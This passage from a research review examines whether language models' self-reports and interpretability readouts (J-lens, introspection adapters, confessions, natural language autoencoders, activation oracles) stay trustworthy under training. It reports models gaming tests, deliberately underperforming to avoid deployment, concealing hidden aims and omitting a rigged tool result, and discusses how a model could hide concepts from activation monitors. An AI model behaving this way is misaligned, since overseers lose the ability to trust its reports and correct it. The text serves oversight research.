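The 37% in the last row is worse than it looks, because the untrained model claimed an injection on 75% of trials without one. The first DeepSeek result looks much better than the second, but it comes from 20 test concepts at the strength that worked best. Over all four strengths, the model named only 70% of the concepts. The later version also tests a wider range of concepts and trains with smaller multipliers.

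A model that ignored its activations would have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, since the wording doesn't reveal whether there is an injection. All these models do far better, even on concepts that were not in their training, so the training improves grounding and accuracy. The task doesn't test completeness, because there is only one thing to report, and it gives the models no reason to hide anything.

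The DeepSeek model's reports still show traces of the answers it was trained to give. When it failed to name "origami", it said "lie", which was one of its 40 training concepts. It raised no false alarms in 60 control trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, if the injected state were present in 1% of conversations, only about one "yes" in six would be right.

#### What the models did not learn

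Thompson and colleagues tested whether this training gives a model a general picture of its own states. After training in detection, their model named only 2.6% of injected concepts, compared with none before. That fits the evidence from Gemma that detecting and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms. Neither adapter significantly changed how well the model could follow an instruction to think about a concept while copying out a sentence.

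Thompson and colleagues also asked about properties of an injected concept. The detection-trained model called all six test concepts living, including "concrete" and "spears". The model trained to name concepts replied "Popes" when asked whether the concept "Popes" was living or nonliving, and gave "champions" as the opposite of "champions". These tests were very small, and the second model may have just learned to output the concept's name whatever the question. But they found no sign that either model could use an injected concept for other tasks, as the contents of a workspace should allow and as the swap from France to China showed in Sonnet 4.5.

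The trained skill also covers a narrow range of directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and scaled them all to the same size. Their Gemma 2 9B model detected about 90% or more of the vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9% of those that pointed elsewhere. So the model had learned to recognise a family of directions, and a suspicion or an intention that arises by itself may not belong to that family.

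The training examples may even discourage reports of such states. In a quarter of them, the prompt suggested one concept while the researchers injected another, and the right answer was the injected one. This makes sense for catching injections, but it rewards the model for not reporting concepts that the conversation has brought up, which are usually what someone wants to hear about when they ask a model what it is thinking.

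The training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school maths fell from 82.8% to 13.0% with the full adapter. The share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with rose from 1% to 23%, with nothing injected. Developers probably wouldn't want to deploy these models, and a report from a damaged copy is only indirect evidence about the original.

### Did the models already know?

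The best argument for this kind of training is that it may remove an obstacle rather than build a skill from nothing. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate without any training in detection, and the bias vector is stronger evidence. The vector is identical on every trial, so it carries no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. The model must therefore rely on its own activations and weights to tell "bread" from "silk".

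False alarms stayed at zero, so the vector didn't simply make the model say yes more often in general. It also helped when the researchers injected concepts at layers after the one where they had added the vector. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly gives the model a more assertive style of reporting. In a further test that supports this conclusion, they started the reply with a claim of detection and asked only for the concept's name. The vector improved naming by 21.9 points, much less than the 74.7-point gain in detection, so the model's main failure had been in saying yes.

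Larger adapters leave more room for new skills, but they too seem to build on what the untrained model already does. In Gemma 2 9B, the layers after an injection gradually turn vectors for different concepts towards one shared direction, which the trained model uses to report an injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the untrained model already transforms the vectors in a similarly regular way, though towards a direction that doesn't trigger a report.

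None of this shows that the information was in the workspace before training. A trained model might report its workspace more readily, or it might have learned to report other activations without going through the workspace. Splitting the injected vectors into a J-space component and a remainder would help distinguish these possibilities. Untrained Claude and Llama models rarely or never name a concept from the remainder. If a trained model could, training would have done more than remove a barrier to reporting, and the model's reports might not come from the contents it reasons with.

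### Training on the weights behind a decision

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report something less unusual than an injected concept and closer to a reason. Both models had already learned the preferences of imaginary decision-makers from examples. The researchers showed each model the correct preference weights for 50 of these decision-makers, then asked about the other 50. They also tested decisions for which the models had received no preference training, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean.

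| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned preferences, after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%. Common sense can't explain the gain on the learned preferences, because those preferences were random.

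For the training answers, Plunkett and colleagues used the random weights they had intended each model to learn, rather than the weights it actually learned. The learned weights differ a little from the intended ones, probably in the direction of common sense, so a model rewarded for reporting them could have gained by guessing, for example, that people like high ceilings. Using the intended weights was meant to avoid rewarding such guesses, although it meant rewarding answers that were slightly wrong about the model.

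The gain on ordinary preferences matters more in practice, since nobody deliberately installs most of a model's preferences. It is also harder to interpret, because the training may only have taught the models to turn common opinions, such as those about cereal, into numbers more skilfully. The study lacks a control in which a second model gets the same training and reports the first model's weights. For both kinds of preference, the study shows that the reports became more accurate but does not establish whether they are grounded.

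### Can another model explain it just as well?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did include a second model. They took the correct answers from interpretability experiments and trained models on three tasks:

1. Given a direction in the activations, describe the kind of text that makes it active.
2. Given an activation from one sentence, predict how the output changes if it replaces the activation in another. With "Paris is the capital of", for example, an activation from a sentence about Rome might change "France" to "Italy".
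3. Given a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B", predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

In each case they trained one copy of a model to explain the original, and trained a different model on the same answers. The original was Llama 3.1 8B in the first row below and Qwen3-8B in the other two.

| Task | Copy of the same model | Different model | Same model, no training |
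|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a direction (score out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Predict a replaced activation (exact answers) | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Predict the effect of a hint (exact answers) | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The copy does best every time, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. On the first task, though, the older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1's directions as well as Llama 3.1 did, with a score of 77. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64 when the translation from the smaller model's vectors was learned from scratch, and 74 when that translation had a better starting point. The advantage on this task therefore comes largely from having activations in a compatible format, which a closely related model also has.

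The hint task avoids this problem because both models receive only text. Whether a hint changes Qwen's answer presumably depends on how confident Qwen is in its original answer, which Llama can't determine from the question. Qwen could still succeed through self-simulation, by silently answering with and without the hint and comparing the results, but that is acceptable for a user who wants to know whether the hint mattered.

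Before training, Qwen said the hint made a difference only 8.6% of the time, although it did in about half the examples. The training therefore rewards the model for reporting one influence that models tend to leave out, but only when the question names that influence. A model might learn to answer "Did the hint matter?" and still omit the hint when asked for its reasons.

### Reporting habits learned in training

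Developers often want to know how fine-tuning has changed a model, including in ways they did not intend. *Introspection adapters* are meant to make the model report these changes. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tuned model's weights as *θ*₀ + *τ*, where *θ*₀ are the original weights and *τ* is the change. The adapter should make the model answer questions about *τ*.

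Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to help all of these copies report their habits. The questions were about unusual behaviour in general, so their wording didn't reveal which habit a copy had. Finally, they used DPO to train the adapter to favour accurate reports over plausible inventions.

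The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were further trained not to admit them. An AI investigator had ten guesses per model. It identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best existing tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter therefore improves candour as well as accuracy, at least in that it undoes a trained denial.

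The adapter also partly worked on a Llama-based copy of the model that caters to the supposed biases of reward models. Over 100 questions, the copy reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported trying to please reward models. By contrast, on the version that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" without showing what the model did about them. An auditor could use the lens to identify a possible aim and the adapter to list habits that might serve it.

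#### When the adapter reports the training set

The adapter tends to report some of the habits it was trained on even when it is applied to a model that has none of them, as the Bayes formula predicts when the evidence is weak. A change to the training set shows this more clearly. When Shenoy and colleagues added 100 models with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, reports of misaligned traits in the relevant AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, even though the tested models were the same and still had those traits. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, but the researchers' explanation is that so many benign examples gave the adapter a prior against harmful traits.

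A single self-report can be weak evidence. On two models that secretly underperform on tests, the adapter produced claims of something like deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% on comparable models without that flaw. If 1% of models had the flaw, one such reply would raise the probability that a model had it to only about 2%. That is still some evidence, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these two models reliably.

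Yet the adapters do seem to draw on knowledge the models already have. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter reduced to almost the simplest possible form and applied at only one layer kept 69% of the full version's performance. A single constant vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Even with no adapter attached, the logit lens showed signs of the habits in the middle of the network.

The hardest habits to report are those already in the original model. Shenoy and colleagues took a model with a hidden habit and trained the adapter on further copies of it, always to report something else. With the adapter, the model still reported the original habit in 8% and 10% of replies for the two habits they tried, compared with none before. When they added the same habits after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Developers would most like to learn about habits already in the original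 model, because no trainer knows to include them in the training examples.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for a training method that rewards honesty directly. After a model answers, it writes a second output, the *confession*, listing what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the answer even if it cheated to get it.

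In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect confessions to work even though models can fool judges. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick is rewarded more often. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick, and the judge can easily confirm it, so admitting the trick should succeed more often than lying.

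One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever the real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy at admitting failures rose to nearly 100%.

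In a comparison on other kinds of bad behaviour, training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say its behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. The result seemed to be the opposite in one test, where the model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and deliberately gave wrong answers. After training, it often admitted to the wrong answers in borderline cases but didn't explain that it had given them to stay below the threshold.

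That omission points to a limit of the argument. A judge can check a wrong answer against the transcript but usually can't check a motive that way, so honesty about motives isn't necessarily the easiest way to earn the reward. A confession judge could catch a falsehood like Mythos's claim that its game strategy had won in runs it never made. In the expenses task, a judge could catch Opus 5's double-counted total but not the model's thought that the grader wouldn't care.

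A confessing model may also rely more on rereading its answer than on self-knowledge. It has access to the activations behind the answer, and Barak and colleagues hope that this helps. They have yet to compare confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about answers that another model wrote. If both were equally accurate, confessions would still be useful for catching misconduct, but a separate model could write them just as well.

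## Could training make the readable channel misleading?

Training a model on what it says about itself can make its reports more accurate, but it can also make them weaker evidence. Suppose a model cheats on coding tests, and the J-lens shows "trick" whenever it does. If developers penalise the model each time "trick" appears, it might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without representing what it does as a trick. In both cases, the model would avoid the penalty and the lens would no longer show "trick".

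Training could break the connection between what an overseer reads and what the model does at three points:

- *Report drift:* the model's reports stop matching its workspace. This has already happened in models that researchers trained to keep secrets.
- *Workspace drift:* the contents of the workspace stop matching what drives the model's behaviour. For the J-space, this is still conjecture, although there is good evidence that training can change the contents.
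- *Description drift:* an outside tool's description stops matching the activations it describes. Researchers have measured this repeatedly, and it can happen even if nothing is wrong with the model.

Workspace drift would be the hardest to notice, because a model could still report its workspace accurately and candidly. Its reports would change whenever the workspace did, but they would leave out whatever was driving its behaviour.

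### When reports stop matching the workspace

Report drift is easy to produce, because a trainer can reward a denial without changing anything else. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) studied several models that other researchers had trained this way. Some answered every question as if the user were a man, others as if the user were a woman, and both kinds denied knowing the user's gender. Another twenty each hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", but never stated it. In all of them, the behaviour depended on information that the model didn't report.

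These cases show that the information was in the models' activations, but not that it was in the J-space. The model that caters to the supposed biases of reward models is a closer match, because training taught it to conceal its aim, but "reward" and "bias" stayed in its J-space.

Training for honest reports can cause a milder version of the problem. Li points out that teaching a model to explain itself may also change its behaviour, so explanations that were correct before training can be out of date afterwards. If a medical model follows users' suggestions in 30% of its diagnoses, for example, developers might train it to report that figure. If the training also makes the model more cautious, the figure will be wrong by the time the model has learned it. Developers can keep measuring the behaviour and updating the answers, but this takes a lot of resources. Li also sees a possible benefit,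 since training a model's behaviour and explanations to agree might push it towards methods it can describe.

### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

The best evidence on whether training can change the workspace comes from an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues call their test of this idea *counterfactual reflection training*.

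The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on ten thousand task prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments and stopped it at a random turn in each. In some transcripts the model had already done something undesirable, in some it had the chance to, and others were a random sample. They then added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

To produce a good answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. They asked it to write two to four paragraphs applying the relevant principles to the task. In one transcript, the model had silenced a failing test by making a form's save function return False, and in its reflection it identified this as deceptive.

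The researchers then deleted the principles and trained the model to write the same reflection without them. If *c* is the interrupted task, *q* the question and *r* the reflection, the training minimises

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *c*, *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the tokens of the reflection. The model got no examples of better behaviour in the task itself, and the J-lens played no part in the training.

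Two tests measured the effect, and neither asked the model to reflect. In the first, the model wrote short progress summaries of 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one in the code. The second used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt gave the model a job and hid a deceptive instruction in the description, such as telling a legal assistant to exaggerate risks to bring in larger fees. Another model graded five responses per case from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (openly deceptive).

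Before the trained model wrote anything, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also appeared in lens readings of its J-space more often than in those of the original model. The researchers removed the J-lens directions for such words from both models, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Average dishonesty score | Planted bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
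| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the directions undid nearly all of the improvement. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the removal also made the original model worse. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original with the directions intact and 0.25 lower with them removed, so about three quarters of its advantage remained, compared with about a sixth on the planted bugs.

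#### Did the new contents do any work?

The planted-bug result is good evidence that the new contents affected the model's behavior, because removing "honestly" and "truth" made a difference.

A less interesting explanation is that removing the direction for "honestly" might make it harder to write an admission. The original model's score didn't change after the edit, which rules out general damage. This narrower effect is still possible, because the improvement came mainly from outright admissions, which the original model made less often.

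The fall in dishonesty would be weaker evidence without the removal test, because other methods also change behaviour using text that appears in training but not afterwards. One is *inoculation prompting*, which *Inoculate or reflect* compares with reflection training. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour. Training on reflections could likewise have made Haiku more honest in a way that had little to do with the J-space, and on the hidden instructions it apparently did so to a large extent.

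But the same experiment gives a reason to trust the lens less. The researchers trained the model only on words it would write after an interruption, yet the training also changed its workspace in tasks with no interruption. An auditor who later sees "ethical" in the lens can't treat it as an independent sign of good character, because the training put it there.

After training, the word "ethical" is evidence of honesty only if it still appears more often in honest runs than in dishonest ones. Suppose that, before training, it appears in 80% of honest runs and 20% of dishonest ones. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that a run is honest by four. If training raises both figures to 95%, seeing the word no longer changes the odds. Gurnee and colleagues show that such words became more common and that removing them affects behaviour, but these findings don't show that the words still distinguish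 honest runs from dishonest ones.

Ordinary post-training also changes the workspace, but the contents can remain informative. In one example, a user says they took either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and no longer feel pain. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, the lens showed "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. The base model showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both. Post-training had added a safety assessment to the workspace that depended on the dose.

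#### What would make the workspace drift?

In the reflection experiment, nothing rewarded the model for behaving badly, so training put no pressure on it to separate the new concepts in its workspace from its actions. Commercial training might create that pressure if some tasks reward cheating while reflection training rewards talk of honesty. A model could then earn both rewards by representing "honest" in its workspace while cheating through processes outside it. Nobody knows whether this would be easier to learn than not cheating.

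Penalising thoughts directly seems riskier. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines developers penalising a model whenever its activations point in the direction for "cat". The model could learn to store the concept somewhere else. Penalising it only after its main training might not help, because the model might reach the same conclusion through related concepts that the probe missed. This is a thought experiment, but research has shown that models can learn to mislead monitors that read their activations.

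The J-space leaves room for a concept to move in this way, because well-practised tasks can bypass it.

### Holding a thought on request

Instructions, as well as training, can change what the lens shows. While copying an unrelated sentence, Sonnet 4.5 could silently do arithmetic or hold a given subject in mind. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top lens word at several layers, and words for the mental act, such as "thinking" and "imagine", also appeared. The given concept almost never appeared without an instruction, and larger models tended to be better at producing it when told to.

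Models are much worse at keeping a concept out, as the trials that brought up "damn" showed. Telling a model to ignore a concept worked better than forbidding it, but still left the concept more active than if nobody had mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect in people, who think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to.

It is therefore harder for a model to keep a suspicious word such as "fraud" out of its workspace, at least by direct suppression, than to put a reassuring word in. A model that can hold the concept of oranges in its workspace while copying a sentence could presumably do the same with honesty while writing a dishonest one, so "honest" in the lens is weak reassurance.

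A model might be better able to hide an incriminating concept by crowding it out with other concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of eight animals followed by colours, a single colour word pushed most of the animals out of the lens readings. But if a model's plan depended on the concept it was hiding, crowding it out could also spoil the plan. Sonnet 4.5 could hold two concepts at once, but it struggled to do multi-step arithmetic silently while thinking about something else.

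The experimenters' instructions and word lists prompted all of these thoughts, so none of this shows that models manage their workspaces to mislead anyone. Models are poor at suppressing a thought when asked, but training could still remove a concept from the workspace, because training changes the weights that produce the thought.

### When descriptions stop matching the activations

The training of a natural-language autoencoder can teach it to write things that aren't true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Training has two stages:

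1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses.
2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions *z* of each activation *h*, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate *ĥ*(*z*). The verbalizer's reward is essentially −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖², so it earns more for descriptions that lead to closer estimates. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same pairs.

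A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned in the first stage. Researchers measure success by how much of the activations' variance the reconstructions recover. That share was 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude tools in the study.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The finished tools don't seem to use a private code, since paraphrasing or reordering their descriptions, or translating them into French, made the reconstructions only slightly worse. But a description in plain English can help the reconstructor even if it is false.

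In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's description of one activation correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming up, but the names it gives are wrong ("Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell").

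#### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and retrained three of their own. A judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses a similar method on a small autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and gives figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tool.

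| Autoencoder | What the judge counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | True claims about themes | 64% |
| Opus 4.6 | True claims about named entities | 28% |
| Opus 4.6 | True claims about details | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, small training set | True claims, before and after the second stage | 21%, then 7.6% |
| Four released tools | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | 76–93% |
| Three retrained tools | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | 78–84% |

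These figures are for claims about the text, because nobody has known answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking. A claim that the text doesn't support might still describe something in the activation, such as a wrong guess about the next word, so the figures don't show that three quarters of an autoencoder's claims about motives are false. But they are a reason to look for other evidence before relying on a single sentence such as "the grader likely won't care".

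Yet the descriptions contain a lot of real information. Given only a description from one of the released tools, another model picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, in effect, that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, and this is its main criticism of the method.

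*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which the first stage of training used deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. By the end of the second stage, the autoencoder recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which accounts for much of the reconstruction. The falsehoods may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

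Training did remove falsehoods that served no purpose. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the first stage, the sentence disappeared early in the second. It was the same every time, so it carried no information about the activation. The training therefore reliably removes useless statements but leaves in false ones that are useful.

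#### More training may not help

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training on Claude models. In Lek and colleagues' three retrained tools, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as the reconstructions improved. Differences in the models or the scoring might explain the disagreement, but neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more reliable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders on tasks closer to an audit, such as catching a fabrication that the model doesn't mention. Performance on every task improved early in training, but long training could worsen it on some. Letting the autoencoder use several layers and token positions, along with other changes, improved its results and reduced false claims.

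Lek and colleagues also show that the usual reward can give a true statement no credit at all. When *h* and the estimate *u* both have length one, the squared error is 2 − 2*h*·*u*. If *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that fit a description *z*, the smallest error the reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four directions is zero, so the lowest expected error is 2. The description "It points left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by making this true statement.

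To fix this, they give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the description. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because the reconstructor can ignore the vertical directions. On three models, the change kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. The training still doesn't reward truth directly, so false but useful wording can remain.

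#### Tools that answer questions

An *activation oracle* answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict the words before or after an activation. At a placeholder token in the question, they add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

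*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*. The oracle was never trained on activations from models with secrets, but it could still recover some secrets. It named the hidden word in the hinting game 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. It also identified instructions hidden in encoded text 59% of the time, against 52%. An outside reader can therefore only partly make up for report drift.

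The question can also lead the oracle to a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple method and found that rewording a question could shift scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder gets no question that could steer its output, which is one reason they give more weight to what it brings up unprompted.

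Even an oracle's correct answer may not come from the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. For example, if a user has described a chest infection, the oracle could identify the topic as medicine without detecting whether the model was thinking about medicine.

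The J-lens is less likely to invent content because it is a fixed formula, but it can become inaccurate when the model is trained further. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted a lens to a base version of OLMo 3 7B and used it on three later training stages without refitting it. This makes the stages easier to compare, but later training might have changed how the model uses a direction, and the lens would still interpret that direction as it did in the base model. The study presents its readings as descriptions, not as evidence that the model used the information.

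### Checking whether the readings still mean anything

As a precaution, developers can keep some readouts out of training. If they penalise a model for certain lens readings, they shouldn't use the same readings to decide whether the penalty worked. This isn't enough, because reflection training changed the lens readings even though it didn't use the lens. Developers would also need to keep some subjects out of the training on reports. For example, they could train a model to reflect on honesty in coding tasks, then test it on privacy or medical advice.

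A second tool helps most if it can detect what the first one misses. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, an autoencoder could name concepts injected into Llama even when Llama answered that it had detected none, so an autoencoder may also detect contents that have moved out of the J-space. But it isn't fully independent of the model being checked, because developers usually build it from a copy of that model, which includes whatever the model has learned.

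Another check is to change the displayed contents and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Gurnee and colleagues did after reflection training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised a version for whole sentences, in which they edit an autoencoder's description, convert the old and new versions into activations, and add the difference to the model. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, it gave odd numbers much more often, while a random vector had less effect. The edit did not tell the model which number to choose, so the description had apparently captured something the model was using. However, the setting was fragile, as small changes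 to the prompt also changed how often the model gave even numbers.

Similar edits to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the description could be wrong or the edit could be too crude. Even when an edit succeeds, other things may also be driving the behaviour. In the reflection experiment, someone who looked only at the 63 listed words would have missed the source of most of the improvement on hidden instructions.

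Tracing the computation by a different method also helps. Opus 4.6 once gave 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged tool had returned 492, and didn't mention the difference. Autoencoder descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate trace indicated that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and had relied more on its own result than on the tool's. The omission still misled the user, but the trace suggests that the model noticed the mismatch as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive.

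The most direct test for workspace drift would start with a model organism whose bad behaviour shows up in the lens. Researchers could penalise the lens words that reveal the behaviour, or train the model on virtuous reflections, and track both the words and the behaviour during training. If "trick" disappeared from the lens while the model kept cheating, that would show that workspace drift can happen. A copy trained only to stop cheating would show how the lens readout changes when the behaviour itself improves.

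Researchers need to fix the measures for such tests in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is a useful example. It uses lists of test-related words and control words to test the J-lens on a model organism, and it takes its range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues' paper instead of choosing the layers that best fit its own labels.

The choice of layer can determine what an auditor finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders at two depths on the model that caters to reward models. Output from the autoencoder just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned about it. Output from the one two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits, but not the belief about reward models that explained them.
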